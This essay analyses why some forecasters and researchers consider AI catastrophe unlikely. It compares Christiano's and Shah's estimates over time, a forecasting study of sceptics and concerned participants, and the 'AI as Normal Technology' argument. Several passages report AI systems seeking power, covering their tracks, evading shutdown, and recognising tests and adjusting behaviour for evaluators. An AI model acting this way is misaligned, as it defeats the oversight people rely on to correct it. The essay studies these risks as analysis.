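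If Shah thought discontinuity had a 10% chance, that branch accounted for seven of his ten percentage points of risk, and he considered a gradual world about 97% safe. His estimate depends heavily on gradual progress whichever row is right, because supposing it false raises the risk from 10% to 70%. Christiano's estimate of the risk would only about double if he lost one of three equal reasons. Yet gradual progress is not a common-mode defeater, because it protects nobody if developers patch each fault and carry on. Shah did not estimate the risk in that case, but he said historical studies of how people have dealt with new technologies could change his mind.

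Removing the assumption of gradual progress has such a large effect because other reasons for optimism depend on it. In a later summary of his position, Shah wrote that three of his considerations become quite weak if progress is discontinuous: that people will notice problems in advance, that AI will become easier to understand, and that rivals will be cautious about racing. That would leave only his criticism of the classic arguments. He put the risk at 70% in that case, so this criticism cannot have reassured him much by itself.

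### How well Shah knew his own reasons

About five months after the interview, Shah reviewed his reasons and found that he had put the emphasis in the wrong place. He wrote that most of his optimism came from the outside view, which means judging a case by how similar cases usually go instead of by its details. He expected warning signs that researchers would not ignore, and he thought the arguments for risk were not watertight. The more technical points made little difference to his estimate and served mainly as examples of how things might go well.

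So Shah, a specialist who had come to the interview with a prepared list, still gave some items more prominence than they deserved. The correction was consistent with what he had called his biggest reason, since gradual progress is supposed to provide warning signs. But it moved the doubts about the classic arguments from near the bottom of the list to the top, and left the prediction about understandable AI with hardly any weight. Refuting that prediction during those five months would therefore have changed his estimate very little.

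Shah's overall number may not have reflected all his reasons either. In a later discussion of the interview, he said that he was pretty pessimistic about discontinuous worlds and that this should perhaps add five percentage points to the 10%. This suggests that the original 10% described a gradual world and gave too little weight to discontinuous progress. If the risk is 10% with gradual progress and 70% without it, a total of 15% implies a probability of about 8% for discontinuity. On this reading, a gradual world is three times as dangerous as in the third row of the table. Shah warned against taking the number too seriously and said that at another time of day he might have answered 80% or 95% instead of 90%.

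### What the five optimists had in common

According to Bergal, who conducted many of the interviews, Christiano, Shah, Adam Gleave, Robin Hanson and Ernest Davis all seemed to expect no sudden jump in AI progress. Bergal supports this with quotations or links for everyone except Davis. Bergal calls this expectation, together with the expectation that people will fix problems as they find them, "a pretty big crux", since researchers at MIRI tended to disagree on both points. They thought that the arrival of human-level AI would be fast and possibly discontinuous, and that developers would have incentives to work around a fault and redeploy the system.

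AI Impacts had chosen these people because they were optimistic, so their agreement is evidence about what optimists tend to believe, but little evidence about whether progress will be gradual. It also doesn't prove that all five estimates would fall sharply if they stopped expecting gradual progress, since only Shah said what his estimate would be in that case.

Still, it reveals a premise that a list of reasons can hide. Christiano did not name gradual progress as one of his saving throws, but at least one of them depends on it. People cannot learn to cope with a problem by trying if the first serious failure leaves no chance to try again. By contrast, they could work out a solution on paper before any dangerous system exists.

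Someone can also accept one half of the crux without the other. Gleave saw little reason to expect a discontinuity, partly because commercially valuable uses of AI would force companies to solve some of the same problems. But he complained that the field seemed almost obsessed with flashy results and paid too little attention to reliability. Someone with his view of progress and a slightly worse view of researchers could be a pessimist.

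Bergal was struck by how few of the arguments relied on technical knowledge of AI safety. Economists or sociologists may be better than computer scientists at predicting whether companies will repair their systems properly, even at the cost of short-term profit. The interviewees' expertise therefore supports their main reason less than one might expect.

### Christiano's estimates since 2019

In 2023 Christiano gave more detailed numbers, which the online post *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. The 46% is made up of the 22% for takeover, 9% for the death of most people from other causes, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other lasting mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia. Fortune (2023)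 reported that he said on a podcast that the chance of doom might be as high as 50-50 shortly after AI reaches human level.

These figures are four to five times the 10% of 2019, but much of the difference comes from what he was counting. The earlier figure did not include wars or dystopias. It also left out takeovers by AIs that other AIs had built, which account for 7 points of the 22% chance of takeover. The closest match to the old 10% is therefore the remaining 15%, the chance that AI systems built by humans take over. But the 15% is a probability of takeover, while the 10% was a share of value, and Christiano did not equate takeover with the worst outcome. He gave an 11% chance that most people die in a takeover, half the chance of a takeover itself. On a comparable basis, his estimate may have barely changed in those four years.

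Christiano's estimate has changed since then. In September 2026, on joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). Two months later, when Patel asked him about the risk of an AI takeover, he said that it looked more like 10% than 1% over the next year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The second answer need not mean a steep rise in two months, because 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms.

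The 2019 estimate of 10% had no end date, so 15% within three years is much more pessimistic. Christiano said in 2019 that the figure would be above 10% if AI came soon, which accounts for part of the change. The notes to an earlier interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano*, give his timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He now sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if developers do not slow down.

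Christiano is also less confident in the saving throws than he was, most clearly in the hope that there is no real problem. Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and he writes that this could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks. Recent incidents suggest to him that the danger is not just theoretical. In 2019 he said it would count strongly against his optimism to see an AI behave well so that people would trust it and it could betray them later. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that AI systems can tell when someone is testing them and already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). That is close to the evidence he described, though a system can adapt to a test without planning a betrayal.

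Coping by trial and error has become harder because there may be so little time for it. Christiano thinks AI could take over all of AI research within several months to several years. The six months after that might bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Such progress could be gradual in Shah's sense, with each system only somewhat better than the last, and still leave people no time to understand one failure before the next system arrives. Shah is right to distinguish gradual from slow, but his optimism requires both that progress be gradual and that each step last long enough for people to learn from it.

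Christiano is also less confident that people will decide not to build dangerous systems. He writes that the AI industry is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He told Patel that slowing down in the middle of rapid progress would have serious downsides, because the leading companies have weak security and others might steal their systems or the methods for building them. In one of the Toronto lectures, he said that an AI resisting a government could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure who was to blame.

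The chance of finding a solution in advance is harder to compare. Patel reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. This does not contradict his earlier estimate of at least one in three, but the hope is now that AI systems will find the solution during the period of rapid progress rather than before it. On whether unaligned AI might not be so bad, Christiano now writes that most people could die if we permanently lose control of superintelligence.

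In 2019 he said incompetence could make several saving throws fail together. In his 2026 statements, speed has a similar effect. It leaves less time for trial and error, alignment research and agreements to slow down, so one development weakens three reasons for optimism that looked separate on his list.

### Shah's reasons in 2026

Shah has changed his mind less. In an earlier podcast episode, 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, he said three observations made him a little more optimistic: people are muddle-headed and not very goal-directed, planes don't crash, and universities have majors in particular subjects. The first is an everyday version of his doubt about machines that pursue a goal single-mindedly.

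In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah, by then head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind but speaking only for himself, still thought things would probably be fine. He said he had "a few different disjunctive reasons" and that none stood out. The first he gave was that no argument he had seen shows that building AI is likely to lead to catastrophic misalignment, although several show that it is plausible enough to justify a lot of work. The second was that people will see many of the problems in advance and do something about them.

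The good behavior of current models was not an important reason for his optimism. His original worry was about systems whose reasoning people can no longer follow, and he thinks success with today's systems is only weak evidence about them.

Shah and Christiano now draw different conclusions from the same kind of evidence. Both accept that training for reward can teach AI systems to cheat. Shah points out that the training tasks last perhaps a week or a month at most, so he would expect a system to learn to want a high score by the end of the task. Taking over the world would require far longer-term goals. He cannot rule out that short-term cheating grows into such goals, but he doesn't consider that the default outcome. He also thinks many reported cases of AI scheming look like role-play of a villain from science fiction, or like a system protecting a value its developers might well approve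 of.

Shah concedes that a misaligned AI could give no advance warning, behaving well until it is powerful enough to take over. Safety methods would then have to work the first time an AI had that ability, after being tested only on AIs that lacked it. But he argues that researchers can still study many of the underlying difficulties beforehand, such as how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisors.

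These two reasons probably don't work as separately as the word "disjunctive" suggests. The first only weakens the argument for catastrophe. In 2019 it was also the only reason that would still hold if AI progress jumped suddenly, and Shah still put the risk at 70% in that case. Unless he has since become much less worried about sudden jumps, most of the reassurance has to come from the second reason, which works only if problems appear early enough for people to fix them.

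## The forecasters who put the risk near 0.1%

The 10% that Christiano and Shah gave in 2019 is high compared with the estimates of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events a year or two ahead but usually no special knowledge of AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists estimated risks to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side had moved the other much after four months, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

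Some readers suspected that the superforecasters gave low estimates because they had barely encountered the case for catastrophe. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested that explanation with a smaller group in April and May 2023.

### Eight weeks of argument

The researchers recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two specialists) who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, whom they expected to put it above 10%. Because the researchers picked people who disagreed, the gap between these groups is larger than the gap between superforecasters and specialists in general.

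Existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. It had to begin before 2100. This definition excludes an AI takeover that leaves most people alive, so it is much narrower than the one Cappelen and colleagues use, which includes a loss of autonomy.

The participants debated on an online forum and in video calls for eight weeks. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the political response to AI that spring rather than to anything a sceptic had said.

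The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and each side could summarise the other's best arguments well. Ignorance of the arguments therefore probably does not explain these sceptics' low estimates, though it may explain those of the least worried respondents in Field's survey. The sceptics were not complacent either. One of them, under the alias Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

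### Four premises, removed one at a time

Rosenberg and colleagues name four main sources of disagreement: how long AI will take to far surpass people in all relevant domains, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and how well society will respond to the danger. They did not ask participants to suppose they were wrong about each of these, but the forecasts allow a rough test of how much the low estimates depend on each one.

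The two groups hardly differed on whether powerful AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If such AI were certain to arrive, the sceptics' estimate would rise to at most 0.12% / 0.90, or 0.13%. Doubt about whether AI will match human thinking this century therefore does almost nothing to lower their estimate.

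The calculations here are only rough, because they divide one median by another, and the sceptic with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the next. In one case, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk was 0.75% if a certain event happened and 0.19% if it did not, while their median overall estimate was about 0.1%. One person could not consistently give all three estimates, because an overall estimate has to lie between the two conditional ones.

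The groups differed far more about what happens after powerful AI arrives. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen. The sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks to keep needing people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and thought AI would learn to act in the physical world much later than it learned to think. They also expected businesses and consumers to adopt it slowly.

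The sceptics were not asked to estimate the risk if this displacement came by 2045. The closest question was about the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, which would be a drastic break with the past. The median sceptic considered this only 2% likely and put the risk at 0.5% if it happened, about five times the estimate made without supposing such rapid change. For some individuals, the timing probably matters more. James said that his view would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd to 24th centuries instead of this one. Flint, by contrast, thought it 75% likely that a robot would be able to assemble a complicated model car by 2030, and put the risk at 1.1% whether it could or not.

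The groups disagreed more about whether AI would have dangerous goals. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes, but nobody tries to kill every cockroach on Earth. Dean argued that deceiving people uses resources, so a deceptive system would perform worse than an honest one and people would notice. Gus thought a sentient AI might be just as happy doing pure mathematics as getting rid of us, and gave a 15% chance that it would seek our extinction. If someone with the group's median estimate of 0.12% agreed with Gus, becoming certain that AI would seek our extinction would raise their estimate to no more than 0.8%.

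A survey of possible outcomes by 2100 shows where the goals matter:

| Route to extinction | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% |
| People use AI to cause it | 0.03% | 0.5% |

The concerned group's estimate is 600 times the sceptics' for AI intentionally causing extinction, but only about 17 times for human misuse of AI. That is what we would expect if the groups mainly disagree about what goals AI systems will have. But the sceptics consider misuse the most likely of their three routes, and it doesn't require the AI to have dangerous goals of its own. Their belief that such goals are rare therefore doesn't count against all three routes, and something else must explain their low estimate for misuse.

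One candidate for a decisive reason is that killing everyone is difficult. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, about eight times the chance they gave to an existential catastrophe. If an event of that size always led to an existential catastrophe, the sceptics' estimate of that risk would rise to about 1%. The concerned group gave 32% for the same event, so most of the disagreement is about how AI could come to kill billions of people, and less of it is about whether anyone would survive.

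The effect of society's response is harder to isolate. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, because they had agreed not to, because it cost too much or for some other reason. The median concerned forecaster gave 4%. Ruling out both this outcome and a failure to develop such AI would leave about 70% of the sceptics' probability, so the risk would rise only from 0.12% to about 0.17%. The sceptics expected particular laws to matter even less. Requiring American developers to test AI systems before deployment would not change the median sceptic's estimate of the risk, and an enforced six-month international pause would lower it only from 0.10% to 0.09%.

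The sceptics relied on people reacting to visible harm. Hank argued that people would try to stop AI or shut it down if it behaved in increasingly harmful ways. Two events by 2030 in which AIs killed large and growing numbers of people would be strong evidence against this, since they would show that AI is dangerous and that the first disaster had not been enough to bring it under control. The median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe would then rise from 0.10% to 1.3%, still far below the concerned group's.

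The result can be 0.12% without any premise being nearly certain. Gus assumes that AI has a 15% chance of seeking extinction. The ratio of the sceptics' two medians gives a 12% chance that an event in which AI kills most people becomes an existential catastrophe. The rest of the chain, in which AI becomes powerful enough in time and society fails to stop it, then needs a probability of about 7%, because 0.15 × 0.12 × 0.067 is about 0.0012. This simplified chain leaves out misuse.

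### What would change the sceptics' minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers, usually known by 2030, would change participants' estimates the most. They collected about 250 ideas and asked participants to forecast the best ones. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what the risk would be if it happened. The researchers used these estimates to calculate the risk if it did not happen.

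They ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much someone expects to learn about the risk from the answer. The study's published examples fit a standard formula from information theory. Write C for catastrophe, as before, and E for the event. A person who gives C the probability p has an uncertainty of

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is greatest at 50% and zero when the person is certain either way. The value of information is the amount by which learning whether E happens reduces this uncertainty on average:

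VOI = H(P(C)) − P(E) × H(P(C|E)) − P(not E) × H(P(C|not E))

For example, someone who puts the risk at 20% might give E a 35% chance of happening, and put the risk at 28% if it does and 15.7% if it doesn't. Learning whether E happens would remove about 2% of that person's uncertainty. The best questions for the concerned group had roughly this value.

Value of information and the removal test can give very different results for the same premise, because only value of information accounts for how likely the premise seems to fail. Learning whether a disaster will happen has almost no value of information for someone who is nearly sure it won't, even if the disaster would multiply their estimate by thirteen. So an estimate can depend heavily on a premise that ranks near the bottom of a list of cruxes. A low estimate also limits how much its holder can expect it to rise. Someone at 0.1% can't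 consistently give more than a 10% chance that their estimate will rise above 1%, since that alone would bring the average of their possible future estimates above 0.1%.

The table gives the median sceptic's answers to some of the questions.

| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people in two events | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |
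| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a year before 2070 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.10% |
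| The computing power needed for leading performance in some field of AI falls 100-fold in a month | 2% | 0.3% | 0.10% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

For the sceptics, the question with the highest value was whether other superforecasters would change their minds. Next came progress in lethal technologies, an AI influencing an election on its own initiative, and developers having to disable an expensive AI because it had sought power. These choices fit the reasons the sceptics gave, since they thought it would be hard to kill everyone and doubted that AI would seek power.

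The concerned group's best question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Shah, would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the group's median estimate would fall to 6%, and a theoretical solution to alignment would lower it to 2%. Neither would change the median sceptic's estimate. The sceptics' estimate evidently doesn't depend on whether theorists solve alignment, although some sceptics expected developers to align AI in practice.

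The best shared crux was whether evaluators would find that AI could replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown. On average, the answer would close about 5% of the gap between a typical pair's estimates. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.20%, and Yael, a concerned participant, put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's only to 0.22%, widening the gap. If they did not, Yael's would fall to 19.4%. The expected agreement comes mostly from the concerned participant lowering their estimate after years in which evaluators don't find these abilities.

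The conditional estimates are rough. Participants spent about an hour on four of the questions and no more than ten minutes on the others. Rosenberg and colleagues asked two questions both ways, with slightly different wording, and each time the median sceptic gave a much higher figure when participants spent longer on the question. The estimated risk after two deadly AI events was 0.32% in the quick version and 1.3% in the slower one. The estimated risk after evaluators found the dangerous abilities was 0.25% in the quick version and 1.0% in the slower one. Quick answers may therefore understate how far the sceptics' estimates would move. With only 11 people in each group, the rankings of many questions could also be due to chance.

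### Several reasons or a slow world

None of these events raises the median sceptic's estimate much above 1%. An optimist with several separate reasons would respond this way, but so could one whose reasons all came from a general outlook that no single event before 2030 could overturn.

Rosenberg and colleagues found signs of such an outlook. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants tended to start from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. But the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned participants thought it was that humanity would survive alongside something smarter.

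A belief in slow change would support at least three of the four premises. It implies that AI will take centuries to displace us, that society will have time to react, and that any attempt to kill everyone will take long enough for people to resist. Simply multiplying the premises' probabilities would not account for this common cause.

The forecasts for the next thousand years seem at first to confirm that the sceptics merely expect the same dangers later. The median chance of severe harm from AI over that period was 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. The concerned group expected most of it before 2100, while the sceptics gave 7.6% for the years before 2100, 12% for the following century and 20% for the eight centuries after that. (These medians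 do not add up to 30%, for the reason given earlier.)

Widening the list of harms narrows the gap between the two groups more than lengthening the period does. The concerned group's estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider list of harms over the same years, the estimates were 35% and 7.6%, a ratio of less than five. Extending the period to a thousand years reduces the ratio further, to 1.3. The sceptics expect a good deal of harm from AI but think extinction very unlikely. They were even slightly more worried than the concerned group about people misusing AI in a way that makes life much worse, with medians of 4% and 2%.

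The question about economic growth tests the slow-world explanation more directly. For a world with growth above 15%, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.5%, while the concerned median was 26%. If slow change were the one decisive reason for the sceptics' optimism, and they would otherwise agree with the concerned group's 20%, they would have put the risk near 20% in a fast-changing world. They would also have to be about 99.4% sure that change would be slow to arrive at their overall estimate of 0.12%. This was one of the questions on which participants spent an hour. The test is imperfect, because high growth can also be a sign that people have AI under control, and two of the 11 sceptics lowered their estimates for that case. But five raised theirs, and the group still stayed far below the concerned participants, so slow change is only one of the reasons for their optimism.

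Distrust of long theoretical arguments probably explains more of their low estimates. Three sceptics said their main disagreement with the other side was over the number of steps between today's AI and extinction. On this view, each step might fail, so the probability that all of them happen is small. Teshi, a concerned participant, replied that one can instead count the things that must go right for humanity to survive. Carlsmith's steps to catastrophe and the layers of Cappelen and colleagues differ in the same way, and the choice between them strongly affects whether catastrophe or survival seems to need explaining.

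These forecasters' distrust of long arguments gives them a reason to discount arguments about power-seeking (an undercutting defeater), so those arguments do not raise their estimate of the risk. Their estimate starts low because humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years and predictions of sudden transformation have often been wrong. Their distrust of such arguments is separate from their belief in slow change, so an event that refutes one may not affect the other. An economic boom, for example, could weaken a sceptic's belief in slow change, but it would not make them trust a philosophical argument about machines' goals.

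The sceptics' strongest crux fits this explanation. The median sceptic would raise their estimate to 1.0% if the median superforecaster came to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, and would lower it to 0.02% otherwise. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people expect trusted peers to change their minds only in response to surprising new evidence. The sceptics don't need to know in advance what that evidence would be, so they may trust a way of judging evidence more than any particular claim about AI.

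On balance, the study suggests that the sceptics' optimism rests on several reasons rather than one, though their four premises are not all independent. The premises about time, society and survival share an expectation of slow change, while the doubt about dangerous goals rests more on distrust of theory. The most useful evidence would be the sceptics' risk estimates if several premises failed together, but the researchers did not ask for forecasts conditional on more than one crux. If the reasons are separate, the estimates should rise roughly in steps as more premises fail. If a hidden common cause connects them, the estimates should jump at some point.

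### The record since 2022

The belief in slow change has since had a partial test. In 2025 the institute scored the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers were by then known, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more:

| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
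|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and specialists assigned 24.6%. The superforecasters' median forecast was that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, but it did so in 2025.

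How far this should move a sceptic depends on whether the misses are independent. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12% only because they are 99.4% sure that change will be slow, and would put it at 20% if they knew change would be fast. Suppose also that the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results are what we should expect if change is slow, and the specialists' are what we should expect if it is fast. If we treat the four results as a single surprise and use the average probabilities, the odds against slow change rise by a factor of about 2.5, and the risk rises to 0.3%. If we treat them as four independent surprises, the factor is about 65 and the risk rises to 5.6%. The right figure is probably closer to 0.3%, since all four results depended on the same general progress in language models.

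Cautious forecasts did better outside AI. Both groups expected too much progress in producing clean hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and the specialists' forecasts were further off. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. Overall, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Accuracy on the short-term questions barely correlated with estimates of long-term risk, so the scores are no guide to whose estimate of catastrophe to trust. The superforecasters' general assumption has a respectable record, but its worst failures were on AI.

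The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. This is a different group from the 11 sceptics, so its answers can't show whether the sceptics have changed their minds. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the panel's experts and superforecasters expect similar AI progress on most questions, and that where they differ, the experts tend to expect more.

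The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow case AI is still only a capable assistant, and in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The sceptics' much lower estimate in 2023 also rose fivefold when they assumed extreme economic growth. Optimists and pessimists agreed that the risk rises because faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt.

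The superforecasters on the panel gave a median 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, higher than the experts' 62%. Some forecasters thought such events would lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, so their low estimates of catastrophe depend on people learning from earlier disasters.

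## The view of AI as a normal technology

The sceptical forecasters expected slow change mostly because the world usually changes slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why AI in particular should follow that pattern. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society.

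Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and deliberately give no probabilities. They think nobody can estimate the risk of AI catastrophe the way an insurer estimates the risk of a car accident from past accidents, or a poker player calculates the odds of a hand. The removal test therefore can't produce a number here, but it can still show which of their claims would hold if adoption turned out to be fast, or if AI suddenly became much more capable.

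### Four claims

Narayanan and Kapoor's basic claim is that AI capabilities, applications and adoption advance at different speeds. Researchers improve AI methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organizations then change how they work to use them. The program AlphaZero played chess against itself and became better than any human within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but this took more than two decades because developers could not let unsafe cars practise freely on public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably the "capability-reliability gap", which matters most where mistakes have serious consequences.

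"AI as Normal Technology" claims that adopting AI will take decades, as adopting electricity did. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for measured productivity. Factory owners didn't gain much until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Hospitals have reasons to adopt AI slowly. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Even where mistakes do little harm, people change their habits slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

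In a separate argument, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI will probably become more capable, but they think people can prevent capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. They also doubt that AI will far outperform people, because people can use AI themselves. Computers beat people at chess largely through speed, which matters less in most real tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests.

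Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that ordinary safety practice can handle accidents, misuse and misalignment. To prevent accidents, engineers already monitor complex systems, limit what each part can access and build in automatic shutdowns. Regulators can also punish carelessness, as when the self-driving company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. Against misuse, they would rely mainly on defences outside the AI model. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a sales pitch from fraud, but an email filter can scan for suspicious patterns.

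"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that a misaligned system would fail early tests. If someone told a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. The paper recommends a general policy of resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and recover instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. The analysis excludes military AI, so some routes to catastrophe remain open even if all four claims are right.

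### What survives if change is fast

| Claim | If adoption is fast | If capability jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, applications and adoption move at different speeds | Survives, but the delays are short | Survives, unless the new systems need little real-world practice |
| Adoption takes decades | Fails | Survives where laws, habits and institutions are the obstacle |
| Capability is not power | Survives, but people hand over power sooner | Survives as a distinction, but systems may gain power that nobody gave them |
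| Ordinary safety practice is enough | Weaker, because tests and regulators have less time | Much weaker, because nobody has practised on milder versions of the threat |

Fast adoption would weaken the safety claim mainly by removing the early tests. A robot that steals does little harm only if its owners try it on errands before they let it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulation would be harder if people adopted AI too quickly for regulators to intervene in time. When they wrote, they had seen no such rush into high-stakes uses. Defences against misuse would suffer less, since email filters and controls on dangerous materials work the same way no matter how many businesses use AI.

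The claim that adoption will be slow would mostly survive a jump in capability. Narayanan and Kapoor call their argument for slow effects "applicable even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because the laws and habits that delay adoption would remain. But terrorists don't have to wait for institutions to approve a system. This was a central point of dispute in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a discussion between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk. Cotra pointed out that AI will take a long time to replace every last job because the most cautious professions hold it back. Slow adoption in those professions would not prevent an explosive harm, which can start in one place.

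Narayanan answered that the world is already badly prepared for pandemics and that it is unclear how much AI adds to the danger. He would like weak models to spread first, so that people can build defences as the models improve. He conceded that it would be "a much tougher situation" if the first model to spread were very strong. The safety claim therefore depends more on gradual progress in capability than the adoption claim does.

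Some of these claims support others. The obstacles to building and adopting products support the forecast of gradual economic effects. The views on capability and power support the safety claim. Narayanan and Kapoor write that control is much more tractable if AI systems are not meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. The policy of resilience follows from the other claims, though much of it, including early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help even if those claims were wrong. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that releasing powerful models openly could make a superintelligence harder to control.

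Narayanan and Kapoor do not plan for superintelligence because they reject "fast takeoff". They describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than today but people remain in control, and they write that without a fast takeoff they see no need to imagine what comes after it. They add that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted electricity. Someone who gives fast takeoff even a 10% chance therefore learns nothing from them about how dangerous it would be.

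Narayanan and Kapoor explain more clearly why they reject fast takeoff in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). They argue that AI could not become superintelligent just by improving its own design, because many of the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems. Their arguments for slow adoption and against fast takeoff thus rely on the same kind of obstacle, and evidence that AI can get around such obstacles would weaken both.

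### One worldview or two arguments

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments don't overlap much, so a reader can accept one without the other. The economic argument is that better capabilities won't remove the barriers to adoption. The safety argument is that people can control AI without aligning it, and that such control requires no scientific breakthrough and doesn't seem particularly hard. Their optimism therefore seems to rest on at least two separate reasons.

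But they also describe their view as a tight bundle of assumptions, and say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. The two statements are compatible because both arguments start from the premise that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it. If each argument has a 20% chance of failing and the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 4%. But if the shared premise has a 10% chance of being false, and both arguments fail when it is, each needs an 11.1% chance of failing for other reasons to bring its total to 20%. If those other reasons are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 × 0.111, or about 11%, nearly three times as high.

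The numbers are only an illustration, but they suggest that the safety argument depends more on there being a limit to how far AI can outperform people than on the speed of adoption. If adoption took five years instead of forty, the argument could no longer rely on having time and early tests, but most of its methods would remain. If AI acting alone became far more capable than people working with AI, auditors might no longer understand what they were auditing, and a system might use persuasion or hacking to get past limits on its access.

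### What would change their minds

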